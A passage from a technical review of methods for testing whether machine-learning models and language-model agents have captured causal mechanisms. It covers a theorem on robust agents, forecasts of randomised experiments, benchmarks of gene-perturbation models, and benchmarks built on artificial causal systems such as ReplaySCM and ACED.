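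Xu doesn't claim that wide training teaches a network the mechanism. The rules used in the test lie inside the range of rules used in wide training, so a network could succeed by interpolating between regimes it had seen, just as the hospital predictor trained on both treatment rules arrived at the right effect by averaging. The linear regression's results make this explanation more likely. The regression only fits correlations, yet after wide training it had the lowest error of the five types of model Xu tried in three of the four economies with large gains, so passing this test is no evidence that a model has grasped the mechanism.

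Xu suggests two experiments that would help settle the matter but doesn't run them in the paper. One would leave an entire range of policy rules out of training and test the model on those rules, much as the ReplaySCM benchmark holds back interventions on artificial systems. The other would widen the range of the training data with a method that uses no economic theory. If that worked equally well, the benefit would come from the wider range rather than the economic structure of the simulated data.

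Wide training may still be useful to someone who has a simulator they trust. But then the knowledge of the mechanism is in the simulator. If the simulator is wrong about a new policy, the network will be wrong too, and there will be no data on that policy to reveal the error.

Results on real data are mixed. As whymacro describes, Siddhartha Chib and Fei Tan trained a network to forecast seven American economic variables, with 90% of its training data simulated from a well-known DSGE model. From 2017 onwards, the network predicted how long interest rates would stay near zero once they were there, but not when they would rise. It also predicted extreme deflation just as inflation surged.

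### What passing every test would prove

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves, roughly, that any agent that makes nearly the best decisions across a large enough set of shifts in conditions must have learned an approximately correct causal model of its environment. A world model is an internal representation of a system's state and of how that state changes.

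The agent in the theorem observes some variables, makes one decision and receives a payoff that depends on the decision and the environment. Its *regret* is the gap between its expected payoff and the best one possible. A shift is an intervention that changes a variable without taking account of the others, for example by fixing its value or adding a constant to it. Shifts can also be random mixtures of such interventions. The agent knows which shift has occurred but can't retrain. The main assumptions are:

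- The decision doesn't affect anything in the environment that bears on the payoff. This is true of a diagnosis but not of a treatment.
- The best decision depends on the state of the environment, so no single choice is always right.
- The environment's variables include all common causes, though the agent needn't observe them all.
- The agent has low regret under interventions on *every* one of these variables, and under all mixtures of them.

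The proof looks for the mixtures at which the agent changes its decision. For example, a sailor gains 1 by going out in calm weather, loses 1 by going out in a storm and gets 0 by staying in port. She should go if the chance of a storm is below 0.5. We want to find out, from her choices alone, the chance p of a storm when somebody sets the air pressure low. We tell her that a storm is certain with probability q, and that otherwise somebody will set the pressure low. The total chance of a storm is

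q + (1 − q)p

As we raise q, an optimal sailor stops going out when the chance of a storm, q + (1 − q)p, reaches 0.5. If she stops at q = 0.375, then p = (0.5 − 0.375) / (1 − 0.375) = 0.2. If we repeat this with the pressure set high, she stops at a different q, which shows that pressure affects storms. If we set the barometer's needle low and then high, she stops at the same q both times, so the barometer has no effect on storms. With enough mixtures, Richens and Everitt can reconstruct every causal link and probability that affects the payoff, including those for variables the agent never observes.

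A less careful sailor who tolerates a regret of 0.1 might stop anywhere between q = 0.31 and q = 0.44, so our estimate of p could be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.27. In general, the error in the reconstructed model grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small, and the model may miss weak causal links. The theorem also has rare exceptions. If a variable affects how much the payoff varies but not its average, we can learn nothing about that variable from the agent's decisions.

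The theorem is about the information in an agent's decisions, not how the agent stores it. A table listing the best decision for every shift would satisfy the theorem as well as a compact set of equations would. The theorem therefore can't show that a model has a reusable internal representation, only that its decisions are as informative as a causal model would be. It also doesn't imply that training for robustness will succeed. If the mechanism can't be identified from the training data, no method of training on those data can guarantee low regret under all the shifts.

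In practice, a tester can try only a few shifts. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that is robust to fewer shifts than their theorem requires to have learned some of the causal structure, but the theorem doesn't establish how much. A network that still performs well under a new interest-rate rule is far from meeting the theorem's conditions.

Later work relaxed some of the assumptions. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember? (2026)*, Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the theorem in 2025 to sequences of decisions that affect the environment, which would cover treatments as well as diagnoses. *General agents contain world models (2025)* has a similar result about the probability that each action moves the environment from one state to another. But these probabilities don't always show whether one part of the environment causes another, and an agent whose goals involve only immediate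 results doesn't need to learn them.

### Why causes may predict worse than correlations

If robust agents need causal knowledge, predictors built on causes should presumably work better in new settings. Nastl and Hardt (*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, 2024) tested this on 16 prediction tasks with real data about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset came from several populations or settings, so they could train predictors on some and test them on another.

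For each task, they used existing research to pick the features that almost certainly affect the outcome, which for diabetes included education and past smoking. They made a second, broader list of features that arguably affect the outcome, such as obesity, which diabetes may also affect. They then trained a wide range of standard methods on each list and on all the available features, which for diabetes included consequences of the disease such as high blood pressure.

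In all 16 tasks, the predictors that used all the features were more accurate than those that used only causal features, both in the original setting and in the new one. They also lost no more accuracy between the two settings. Adding consequences of the outcome to the causal features improved accuracy in new settings. Methods designed to find causal or invariant relationships did no better than ordinary methods trained on the selected features.

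Nastl and Hardt explain why this doesn't contradict the theory. The mathematical guarantee for causal predictors concerns the *worst* case, in which interventions on the features can be arbitrarily large. Suppose a predictor based on causes classifies 70% of people correctly everywhere, while one based on symptoms classifies 85% correctly at home and 78% in a new region. The second loses accuracy in the new region but is still the better predictor, and it would fall behind only if a larger shift pushed it below 70%. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, causal features likewise did better only after a strong shift.

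The guarantee also requires the data to include every direct cause of the outcome, which real datasets rarely do. For predicting deaths in hospital, the strict list had 5 of the 7,491 features. If unrecorded causes differ between two populations, the relationship between the recorded causes and the outcome will differ too. This may be why the causal predictors didn't even keep their accuracy better. Symptoms can partly make up for missing causes, because they carry information about the outcome whatever caused it.

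These results are compatible with the theorem about robust agents. The theorem requires success under every local shift, including extreme ones, whereas each dataset had only the differences that existed between its populations. The theorem also doesn't imply that an agent should ignore symptoms. A doctor who knows that diabetes raises blood pressure will use a high reading as evidence of diabetes, but she will stop relying on blood pressure if she hears that a new ward gives everyone drugs to lower it. She needs the causal model to know when a symptom is still informative.

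A network's success in a new hospital or region is weak evidence that it has captured a mechanism, because predictors that used every available correlation performed best in those settings.

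## Comparing a model's predictions with the results of real experiments

A randomised experiment provides a cleaner test of a model than data from a new hospital or region, which differs from the old one in many ways at once. Researchers assign a treatment at random, so only chance and the treatment can make the treated and untreated groups, called arms, differ. The difference in average outcome between the arms therefore estimates the effect of the intervention. To predict that difference before anyone has measured it, a model has to predict what happens when somebody intervenes.

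### The procedure

1. Choose experiments whose results the model cannot have seen, such as those first reported after its training data end.
2. Write the questions from the experiment's plan, without looking at its results. Each one fixes the treatment, the people, the outcome, the date of measurement, the units and which arm to subtract from which.
3. Give the model the plan but no internet access, and record its predicted effect for every question.
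4. Record predictions from simple baselines too. One predicts no effect every time, another predicts the average effect in other experiments, and a third copies the most similar earlier experiment.
5. Compare all the predictions with the measured effects, scoring sign, ranking and size separately.

The sign is the easiest part to get right by a shortcut, because researchers mostly test treatments they expect to work.

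Correlation measures how well a model ranks effects, but not whether it predicts their size correctly. If a model always predicts exactly twice the true effect, its correlation with the truth is 1. But for a true effect of τ, its squared error is (2τ − τ)² = τ², the same as if it had predicted zero. Halving the predictions would make them perfect, but the tester has to learn that correction from other experiments.

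A tester can also check the predicted sizes of effects by fitting a line between predictions and outcomes, but the slope depends on which variable is treated as a function of the other. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five language models how much each of 269 changes to a machine-learning program would alter its score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82% of the time, and the squared correlation (R²) between its predictions and the outcomes was 0.49. The researchers fitted its predictions as a function of the outcomes, found a slope of 0.61, and concluded that the model underestimates large changes.

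Any forecaster with incomplete information understates large changes on average, because some of what makes a change large is unforeseeable. With an R² of 0.49, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have a slope of 0.49 when predictions are regressed on outcomes, compared with 0.61 for Opus. Regressing outcomes on predictions instead gives Opus a slope of 0.49 / 0.61, or about 0.80. So when Opus predicted a change of 1 unit, the actual change averaged about 0.8 units, which means Opus mildly overstated it. Someone deciding how to act on a forecast needs this second slope.

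### Why effects are harder to fake than levels

Suppose researchers have run hundreds of experiments on messages that encourage people to vote, save or get vaccinated. The share of people who do so without a message has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across experiments, while the effects of the messages average zero, with a standard deviation of 3 points. If a model predicts the usual share in each setting for both arms, its predictions will have a correlation of 0.99 with the outcomes in the treated arms. But it predicts that every message has zero effect, so it can't identify which messages work.

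Subtracting one arm's average outcome from the other's removes the effect of whatever the arms have in common, including the population, the season and the wording of the question. It also exposes confounding, because a predictor that learned from the hospital's raw records that the drug looks harmful would get the sign of a trial's result wrong.

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested how accurately three small language models predicted individual answers and treatment effects. They used an experiment that tried 11 ways of changing climate attitudes and behaviour on 59,508 people in 62 countries. They asked the language models to answer as each participant would, and compared them with ordinary regressions fitted to human answers. The language models' errors on individual answers were only 1.07 times as large as the regressions',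 but their errors on treatment effects were 2.10 times as large, at about 9 percentage points compared with about 4.

Choosing a model by its accuracy on levels can make its predictions of effects less accurate. Li and Ji tried several prompts on the control group, as a researcher with no experimental results would have to. The prompt that showed the model examples from similar respondents had the lowest error on individual answers, but it increased the error on treatment effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. A prompt that told the model to reason from a theory of values, beliefs and norms reduced the error on treatment effects in eight of nine combinations, but it was not consistently more accurate on individual answers.

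### How sampling noise limits the score

Even a model that knew every true effect would not match the measured ones exactly, because each experiment has a limited number of participants. Let V be the variance of the true effects across experiments and s² the average squared standard error of the measurements. The highest correlation a forecaster can expect, known as the noise ceiling, is

ceiling = √(V / (V + s²))

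Suppose the true effects have a standard deviation of 3 points, and each arm has 500 people, about half of whom say yes. The standard error of the difference is then about 3.2 points, and the ceiling is √(9 / 19), or 0.69. With 5,000 people per arm, the ceiling rises to 0.95.

If the model's errors are unrelated to the sampling noise, its expected correlation with the measured effects equals its correlation with the true effects times the ceiling. A measured correlation of 0.50 in the smaller experiments therefore suggests a correlation of about 0.73 with the true effects. Noise also adds s² to every forecaster's mean squared error, so a tester can subtract s² to estimate the error against the true effects. If V is unknown, the tester can estimate it by subtracting s² from the variance of the measured effects.

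When the noise is large compared with the effects, good and bad forecasters get similar scores. In *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026) studied two field trials that promoted COVID-19 vaccination, one in Sweden with five treatments and one in Ghana with three. They trained four language models on a pilot sample of one-fifth of each trial, then had the models predict the effects in a separate three-fifths. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in percentage points.

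| Forecast | Sweden | Ghana |
|---|---|---|
| Language models trained on the pilot | 2.3 to 3.0 | 6.1 to 13.3 |
| The pilot's own estimates | 1.7 | 11.9 |
| No effect from any treatment | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Error that noise alone can produce (97.5th percentile) | 3.5 | 14.3 |

All the forecasts pass, including the one that predicts no effect, so passing is no evidence that the language models learned anything about the treatments. Their predictions for Sweden mostly reproduced the pilot results. A cash payment raised vaccination by 1.6 percentage points in the pilot and 4.7 in the held-out sample, and the models predicted between 1.6 and 2.8. Yet more than 80% of the vaccination rates they predicted were within sampling noise of the real ones. Training the models on other vaccination studies instead of the pilot did not help much. The four models then predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points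 for the Swedish payment.

### Language models and social science experiments

*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of this kind and used far more data. It covered 70 pre-registered survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants. In a pre-registered experiment, researchers publish their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only the results that worked. The team had GPT-4 simulate how people would answer after seeing each experiment's materials, and took the difference in answers between the simulated groups as the predicted effect.

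GPT-4's predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects, as high as or higher than that of human forecasters. The correlation was 0.90 for experiments whose results were unpublished and so could not have been in GPT-4's training data, which is strong evidence that the model was not just recalling results. But Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, points out in a commentary on the version that *Nature* published in 2026 that the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. He adds that combining the model's forecasts with human ones was more accurate than using either alone.

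Predicted and observed effects can correlate across many experiments partly because the forecaster knows which kinds of experiment produce large effects. A forecaster might know that a new argument moves opinions on an obscure policy more than on abortion, without knowing which of five arguments about the same policy works best. Testers should therefore also score how well the forecaster ranks the treatments within each experiment.

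Other early studies gave similar results. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, compared forecasts for a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the observed effects at 0.89, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, reported 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments in economics, but found that experiments involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas were harder to predict. All 276 came from well-known published work, so some of that accuracy may come from recalling the published results.

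Correctly predicting the direction of a few effects is weak evidence that a model grasps the mechanism behind them. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o simulate groups of people making foreign-policy decisions. The simulated effects matched the direction of the human ones in five of six comparisons, but random guessing would do at least that well 11% of the time. The human study, published in 2022, had found that discussion did not significantly weaken individuals' biases. A forecaster who knew about those biases and assumed that groups share them would probably have scored well too, without any model of how groups deliberate.

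The most demanding test so far is Vivalt's *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026). She gave newer models the registered plans of studies, nearly all randomised, whose results first appeared after each model's reported training cutoff. She excluded papers with any earlier disclosure. GPT-6 Astra answered 862 questions from 21 papers released from May 2026 onwards. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations of the outcome, compared with 0.082 for a baseline that predicted the average effect in the other papers.

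For papers that gave standard errors, Vivalt also subtracted the sampling noise from each forecaster's mean squared error.

| Forecast | Mean squared error | After subtracting noise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0236 | 0.0145 |
| Average of other papers | 0.0414 | 0.0323 |
| No effect | 0.0474 | 0.0383 |

Nearly 40% of Astra's apparent error was noise in the experiments. Without that noise, its error was 55% lower than the error from predicting the average of other papers, so its predictions identified to a considerable extent which treatments would have larger effects. Unlike the Swedish and Ghanaian trials, this test showed a difference in accuracy between the model and the baselines.

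The overstatement of effect sizes had also mostly disappeared. Vivalt fitted lines relating the forecasts of Astra and two Claude models to the experimental results, and the slopes were between 0.86 and 0.90, where 1 is ideal. Better models may not be the only reason, since she asked them to predict the effect directly instead of simulating respondents, and her studies were mostly economic interventions rather than survey experiments.

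A registered plan can also give clues to an experiment's result, because it often reveals what the researchers expect and sometimes includes pilot findings. Vivalt found similar accuracy after removing papers whose plans reported them, so pilot findings don't explain the accuracy. The researchers' expectations are harder to remove, and may be part of why forecasts tended to be more accurate when the plans were longer.

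### Foundation models of cells and gene perturbations

Biologists can test a model against thousands of interventions at once. In a perturbation experiment, they switch a gene off or turn it up, then measure how the expression (level of activity) of the other genes in the cell changes. A foundation model of cells is a large neural network trained on expression measurements from as many as tens of millions of cells, mostly without perturbations. If such a model has learned which genes control which, it should be able to predict the effects of switching off a gene for the first time.

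GEARS, an early neural network for this task, seemed to succeed. The paper that introduced it, *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* (2023), compared it with an existing deep-learning model and two simpler baselines. One baseline predicted no change, and the other passed the effect of a perturbation along an estimated network of genes. Neither baseline simply averaged the results of the perturbations in the training data.

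In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) compared five foundation models and two other deep-learning models, including GEARS, with simple baselines on single and double perturbations. None did better than the baselines. One baseline for double perturbations adds up the two single effects and uses no information about how the genes interact. If switching off gene A raises a third gene's expression by 2 units and switching off gene B raises it by 3, this baseline predicts a rise of 5 when both are switched off.

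Other groups found much the same. In *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms*, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) described a simple baseline that beat the best deep-learning methods. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reported that a method without neural networks did at least as well as deep models on a related task, predicting how a new group of cells will respond to a stimulus already tested on other groups.

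### The dispute over metrics

Defenders of the foundation models reply that the usual scores measure the wrong thing. Many perturbations produce similar changes, perhaps because damaged cells show a common stress response. *Systema*, a framework for evaluating these predictions, calls this *systematic variation*. One measure of it is the average cosine similarity between each perturbation's changes and the mean change over all perturbations. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of changes are proportional and 0 when they are orthogonal.

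Suppose the shared response accounts for 90% of the squared size of every perturbation's changes, and the specific parts are orthogonal to it. A baseline that always predicts the shared response, without using the identity of the gene, then has a cosine similarity of √0.9, or about 0.95, with the truth. A perfect model scores only 0.05 higher, a difference that measurement noise can easily hide. A high score or a tie with the baseline would therefore be weak evidence about whether a model has the mechanism.

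*Systema* found that, on ten datasets, predicting the average expression of all perturbed cells, or a slightly more refined average for pairs of genes, did about as well as three established methods. The natural remedy is to subtract the average response from both the prediction and the experimental result, then score what remains.

Comparing whole expression profiles is worse still, because most of a cell's profile barely changes. *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (2026) found that all the models it tested could approximate the overall profile after a perturbation, but that their predictions correlated only modestly with the changes. Language models show the same gap between levels and effects. In one dataset, models that represent each gene by a written description of its function were particularly good at predicting the genes that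 changed most, so some of the useful information came from what biologists had already written about those genes.

Researchers can also test the metrics themselves. *AmbiModBench* (2026) does this with repeated measurements of 490 perturbations:

1. Take the average response to all the perturbations, which contains nothing specific to any of them.
2. Take an independent measurement of one perturbation's actual response.
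3. Blend the two, raising the share of the actual response from 0 to 100%.
4. Score each blend against further measurements of the same perturbation.

A good metric should rise steadily as the blend contains more of the specific response. The score at 100% is roughly what a repeat of the experiment would achieve, so it serves as a practical noise ceiling. The benchmark also shuffles the responses among the genes. Some metrics compare only the overall distribution of values, so they give the shuffled prediction the same score as the original, even though the shuffle assigns responses to the wrong genes.

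A tester can also get past the shared response by reversing the question, giving the model the changes in a cell and asking which perturbation caused them. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026) reports that GEARS and two other models built to predict responses performed close to chance on such a test, in a cell type absent from their training data. A model that had captured what each gene specifically does should have scored better, unless the new cell type worked too differently from those in the training data.

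The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* concludes that "the jury is still out" on whether foundation models outperform simple baselines. It says that many benchmarks favour the baselines, but that several recent ones use metrics on which foundation models do better. It recommends choosing a metric to suit the intended use. Someone deciding which gene to study next needs accurate predictions of the specific response, even if that is a small part of the total.

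### Predicting from similar experiments

Suppose ten earlier trials of related drugs each raised recovery by about 0.1. A forecaster who has read them will predict 0.1 for the hospital's drug and be right, without knowing how the drug works. Randomisation protects the measured effect from confounding, but a forecaster can still predict that effect without using a mechanism.

A forecast based on similar past experiments is a much stronger rival than a forecast of zero or an overall average. Using an older collection of development studies, Vivalt predicted each study from others that tested the same kind of intervention on the same outcome. Her median error was 0.093 standard deviations, compared with 0.053 for Astra. The two samples contain different experiments, so this doesn't prove that Astra would beat such a forecaster. A tester would have to give both of them the same new experiments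 and check whether the model still predicts better when nothing similar has been tried.

*A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction* (2026) found that models of cells made reliable predictions when a perturbation's response was close to one in the training data. A user can estimate this closeness in advance by measuring the distance from the *predicted* response to the nearest training response. But a small distance is weaker evidence of accuracy if the training data contain nothing from the new gene's family. Holding out entire families is therefore a much stricter test than holding out genes at random, which usually leaves close relatives of the test genes in the training set.

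New combinations of treatments can be informative even when each treatment is familiar. Suppose the hospital's drug works through a certain receptor, and a second drug, which has no effect on recovery alone, blocks that receptor. Adding the drugs' separate effects from past trials gives 0.1 for the combination, but the mechanism implies zero. Language models seem weaker on questions like this. According to *The AI interviewer*, Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to replicate 154 psychology experiments and recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. Noise may explain part of the gap. In a standard design with two treatments, the standard error of an interaction is twice that of a main effect, so more of the interactions in the original experiments may have been false positives or poor estimates.

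A tester can also change the part of an intervention that is meant to cause its effect. Li and Ji rewrote a message about the scientific consensus on climate change so that its persuasive force was reversed. The predicted effect on belief fell by 4.5 points, as it should, but the predicted effect on behaviour fell by only 1.3 points. When they removed the message's persuasive force instead of reversing it, the predicted effect on behaviour rose by 3.5 points. Belief and behaviour were also much more strongly correlated in the model's simulated answers (0.39) than in the human data (0.11). The model may have been basing its predictions of behaviour on its predictions of belief. Nobody tried the rewritten messages on real participants, so these figures show how the predictions respond to a message's content, but not how accurate they are.

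## Testing models on artificial systems whose causes are known

In an artificial system, a tester can try any variation on an intervention, including the kind for which Li and Ji had no human results. The tester writes the equations, usually as an SCM, and hides them from the model. A program generates data from the equations and can also compute the correct result of any intervention, including those the model never evaluated, and repeat the intervention until the sampling noise is negligible.

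The tester can also assign causal roles at random. In a real greenhouse, watering affects growth, and a language model has learned this from its training text. In an artificial one, a random draw can decide whether watering causes growth, is only correlated with it or is unrelated to it. Knowledge of real greenhouses then doesn't help, so a model that reliably identifies the causes must be inferring them from the data. Random roles also keep a forecaster from succeeding by relying on earlier trials of similar treatments, because those trials have no bearing on a newly drawn system.

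### Replaying a mechanism under new interventions

*ReplaySCM* (Batzoglou, 2026) requires a model to write a complete causal mechanism that a computer can run, whereas many benchmarks score answers to separate causal questions. Each problem hides a system of 6 to 10 yes-or-no variables. Three of them are roots, which nothing else in the system affects. Each of the others follows a logical formula built from operations such as "and", "or" and "not". The model sees 8 to 11 small tables of data, called worlds, each showing the system under one intervention or none. It must write a formula for every variable that isn't a root. The labels are shuffled, so X1 may come last in the causal order.

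A scoring program checks the formulas by replaying them:

1. Reject the answer if the formulas run in a circle, with a variable depending on itself.
2. For each row of a world, give the intervened variables their assigned values and copy the remaining roots from the data.
3. Compute all the other variables from the model's formulas, in causal order.
4. Compare the results with the true values. One wrong value fails the whole world.
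5. Do the same for eight held-out worlds, whose interventions the model has not seen.

A tiny hospital with no randomness shows why the last step matters. Let X1 mean that a patient is severely ill, X2 that the drug is in stock, X3 that she gets the drug and X4 that she recovers. Doctors treat severe patients whenever they have the drug, and patients recover if they are mild cases or get treatment:

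- X3 = X1 and X2
- X4 = (not X1) or X3

Suppose a model writes the first formula correctly but gives the second as X4 = (not X1) or X2, which makes recovery depend on the stock instead of the treatment. Without intervention, severe patients get the drug exactly when it is in stock, so the wrong formula fits every row. A held-out world then sets X3 to 1, perhaps because another hospital lends the drug.

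| X1 (severe) | X2 (in stock) | X3 (set to 1) | True X4 | X4 from the wrong formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The error shows up in the third row. Real ReplaySCM problems also include interventions in the training worlds, which rule out many such rivals but not always all of them.

This design avoids two problems with ordinary question-and-answer tests. A set of formulas commits the model to an answer for every intervention, not just the few a tester asks about. And because a program does the replaying, an arithmetic error can't cause a correct mechanism to be marked wrong. ReplaySCM therefore tests fairly directly whether a model can discover a mechanism, but not whether it would use its own formulas to answer questions.

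### What the replay scores mean

Batzoglou tested models available by April 2026. The main set of 250 problems identified which variables were roots but not the causal order of the rest.

| | Fitted all training worlds | Also replayed all held-out worlds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 62.8% | 29.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.6% | 16.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.4% | 12.0% |
| Structure search plus formula fitting | 99.6% | 62.0% |
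| Exhaustive-style formula search | 90.0% | 53.6% |

The last two rows are for ordinary search programs with no language model. Their results show that the data usually contain enough information to find formulas that fit. But the programs had a large advantage, because they could try huge numbers of formulas, while the language models could not run code or use any other tool. A model that could never do this search unaided might easily write a program to do it. The comparison therefore shows what the models could do without tools, but is weak evidence of how well a model with a computer could assist a scientist.

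GPT-5.4's fall from 62.8% to 29.2% looks like a failure to generalise. However, the first search program fitted nearly everything and still failed on some held-out world in 38% of problems. Often, then, several mechanisms fitted the training worlds and the solver had picked a wrong one. To measure this, Batzoglou took 100 of the systems and added training worlds until no rival mechanism that the models or search programs had found still fitted. On the original version of those 100 problems, GPT-5.4 had fitted the training worlds in 62% and replayed everything in 31%. On the strengthened version both figures were 43%. Every language-model answer that fitted the training worlds now replayed all the held-out ones as well. So the original drop came mostly from ambiguous data, and the failures that remain are failures to find any mechanism that fits. (The extra data also made the prompts longer,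 which may be why fewer answers fitted.)

The scores for causal structure also need careful reading. A variable's parents are the variables that directly affect it. GPT-5.4's parent score on the main set was 0.891 on the F1 scale, which combines the share of claimed links that are real with the share of real links found and has a maximum of 1. Yet its whole parent map was correct in only 28% of problems, because a single variable with the wrong parents makes the map wrong. GPT-5.4 found exactly the right parents for 74% of variables. At that rate, if errors were independent, it would get every variable right in 30% of sets of four and 22% of sets of five.

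F1 scores also need a baseline. In Deb, Shah and Krishnan's *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (2026), graphs drawn at random, without any data, scored 0.236. GPT-5.4 scored 0.229 when it could choose interventions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.317 and a classical algorithm scored 0.427. Random graphs did well because the true graphs were dense. If six of the ten pairs in a five-variable system have a causal link, random guesses will get some of them right. The weakest model on ReplaySCM's main set scored 0.391, so a score of 0.891 there is well above guesswork.

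Two variations on ReplaySCM help show what the models find difficult. In the first, the models also had to work out which variables were roots. GPT-5.4 fitted the training worlds in only 8% of these problems, while the search programs still did so in at least 90%. In the second, the models received one valid mechanism and had to produce a different one that fitted the same data, along with an intervention that would distinguish the two. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 95% of these problems, although it had found a fitting mechanism from scratch in only 11% of the corresponding originals. Evidently, it could work with a given mechanism, and even design an intervention to test it against another, far more reliably than it could discover one.

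### Using evidence and choosing it

ReplaySCM gives the model experiments that have already been chosen, so it doesn't test the separate ability to decide which experiments to run. Scientists usually have to make that decision themselves. For example, a researcher who knows only that fewer patients are recovering, and has 25 things she could change, must choose what to test before she has any trial results to interpret.

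*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around this difference. Its main part tests language-model agents that can run experiments and code. Each agent takes charge of a production system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, whose output has fallen. The agent can see about 26 measurements and adjust about 25 controls. Some controls act on the hidden cause, while others only relieve symptoms, do harm or do nothing. The names and units are realistic, but the roles are assigned at random. The agent may run 15 experiments, each on 400 units, before it recommends a fix and explains the cause.

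In one greenhouse, for example, the plants get water 12.1 times a day, and the best rate is 25.6. The wrong rate causes a hidden nutrient problem that damages the leaves. Soil moisture correlates with yield only because both depend on when the crop was planted. Correcting the watering rate raises the yield of a typical unit from about 690 to 1,040 grams per square metre per week.

The benchmark has nine causal structures, and in each one, anyone who picks a fix from correlations without testing it will fail. The percentages show how often three agents found a working fix.

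| What misleads the agent | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| A variable that shares a cause with the outcome looks like its cause | 53 | 61 | 61 |
| A filter decides which units appear in the records | 58 | 56 | 50 |
| The helpful direction looks harmful in the records | 38 | 56 | 39 |
| The cause is hidden and only one setting reaches it | 65 | 83 | 61 |
| One control improves the reported outcome but not the true one | 72 | 78 | 72 |
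| Only a middling dose works | 37 | 72 | 61 |
| Two controls work mainly in combination | 3 | 61 | 50 |
| Two separate causes each explain part of the loss | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another | 0 | 6 | 0 |

ACED scores the repair and the explanation separately. It grades the repair by simulating it on the true objective, which the agent never sees:

benefit = (result with the agent's fix − result with no fix) / (result with the best fix − result with no fix)

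A repair passes if it scores 0.9 or above, which in the greenhouse means a yield of roughly 1,005. The explanation must name a measurement that tracks the hidden cause, list the misleading correlates and state which way each lever works. The average score on these items must reach 0.8. When there is only one lever, an agent that names the wrong measurement can score at most 2/3 and fails.

GPT-6 Astra passed both parts in 43% of worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%, though these figures are imprecise because they come from only 54 worlds. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the models with downloadable weights passed both in under 4%.

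The other part of the benchmark gives the agent the causal question, such as whether one named variable affects another. Nine of 17 models answered at least 96% of these yes-or-no questions correctly in at least one set-up. On harder tasks, such as choosing a treatment that helps without harming a protected group, Opus reached 94% and Gemini 90%. When Opus had to guess without data, it was about as accurate with realistic variable names (45%) as with meaningless ones (44%), so realistic names helped little.

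The two parts differ in their variables, time limits and scoring, so the difference in results may not come from agents having to choose their own evidence. Gemini's results fit that explanation, but Astra, the best at repairs, got no more than 77% on the harder posed questions, where agents had only four turns. A controlled comparison would keep the system the same and change only who chooses the experiments.

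### When the experiments are well chosen

*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could find which variables, all with meaningless names, directly affect an outcome Y. Suppose each unit of A adds 2 to B, and each unit of B adds 3 to Y. Raising A by 1 without holding B fixed will raise Y by 6, although A affects Y only through B. The agent has to hold B fixed to discover that A has no direct effect. If A also had a direct effect of −6 on Y, the two effects would cancel, and the experiment that leaves B free would show no effect.

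One mid-range model identified the correct structure in 14 of 15 systems when given data from experiments that held the other variables fixed, but in only 9 when given as much data from experiments that let them vary. Fifteen systems is a small sample, but the analysis of 3,802 runs with linear equations is consistent with this result. Among the errors that Liu and colleagues could trace, 94.4% arose before the agent had made any comparison that could reveal the direct effect.

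They describe these as errors of experimental design, which may be too narrow, because some agents also failed to use the evidence they had. In 80% of the linear runs with stored observations, the agent had collected enough data to identify the direct causes without another experiment but never did the necessary analysis.

A larger budget raised the agents' scores but did not fix their experimental method. With a budget 125 times as large, their success rate at finding the structure of linear systems rose from 17% to 78%, yet only 15% of runs at that budget included even one properly controlled experiment. The agents mostly used the larger budget to test more variables.

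### Where the investigations stopped

The simulator can grade every setting an agent tries, so Chen and colleagues could trace how far each repair progressed. The table gives the percentage of worlds in which an agent reached each stage during its first run.

| | Tested a true lever by itself | Tested it in the helpful direction | Ran a working fix | Recommended a working fix | Also explained it |
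|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94 | 89 | 50 | 50 | 41 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 87 | 44 | 50 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 54 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| All 12 models | 55 | 49 | 20 | 20 | 11 |

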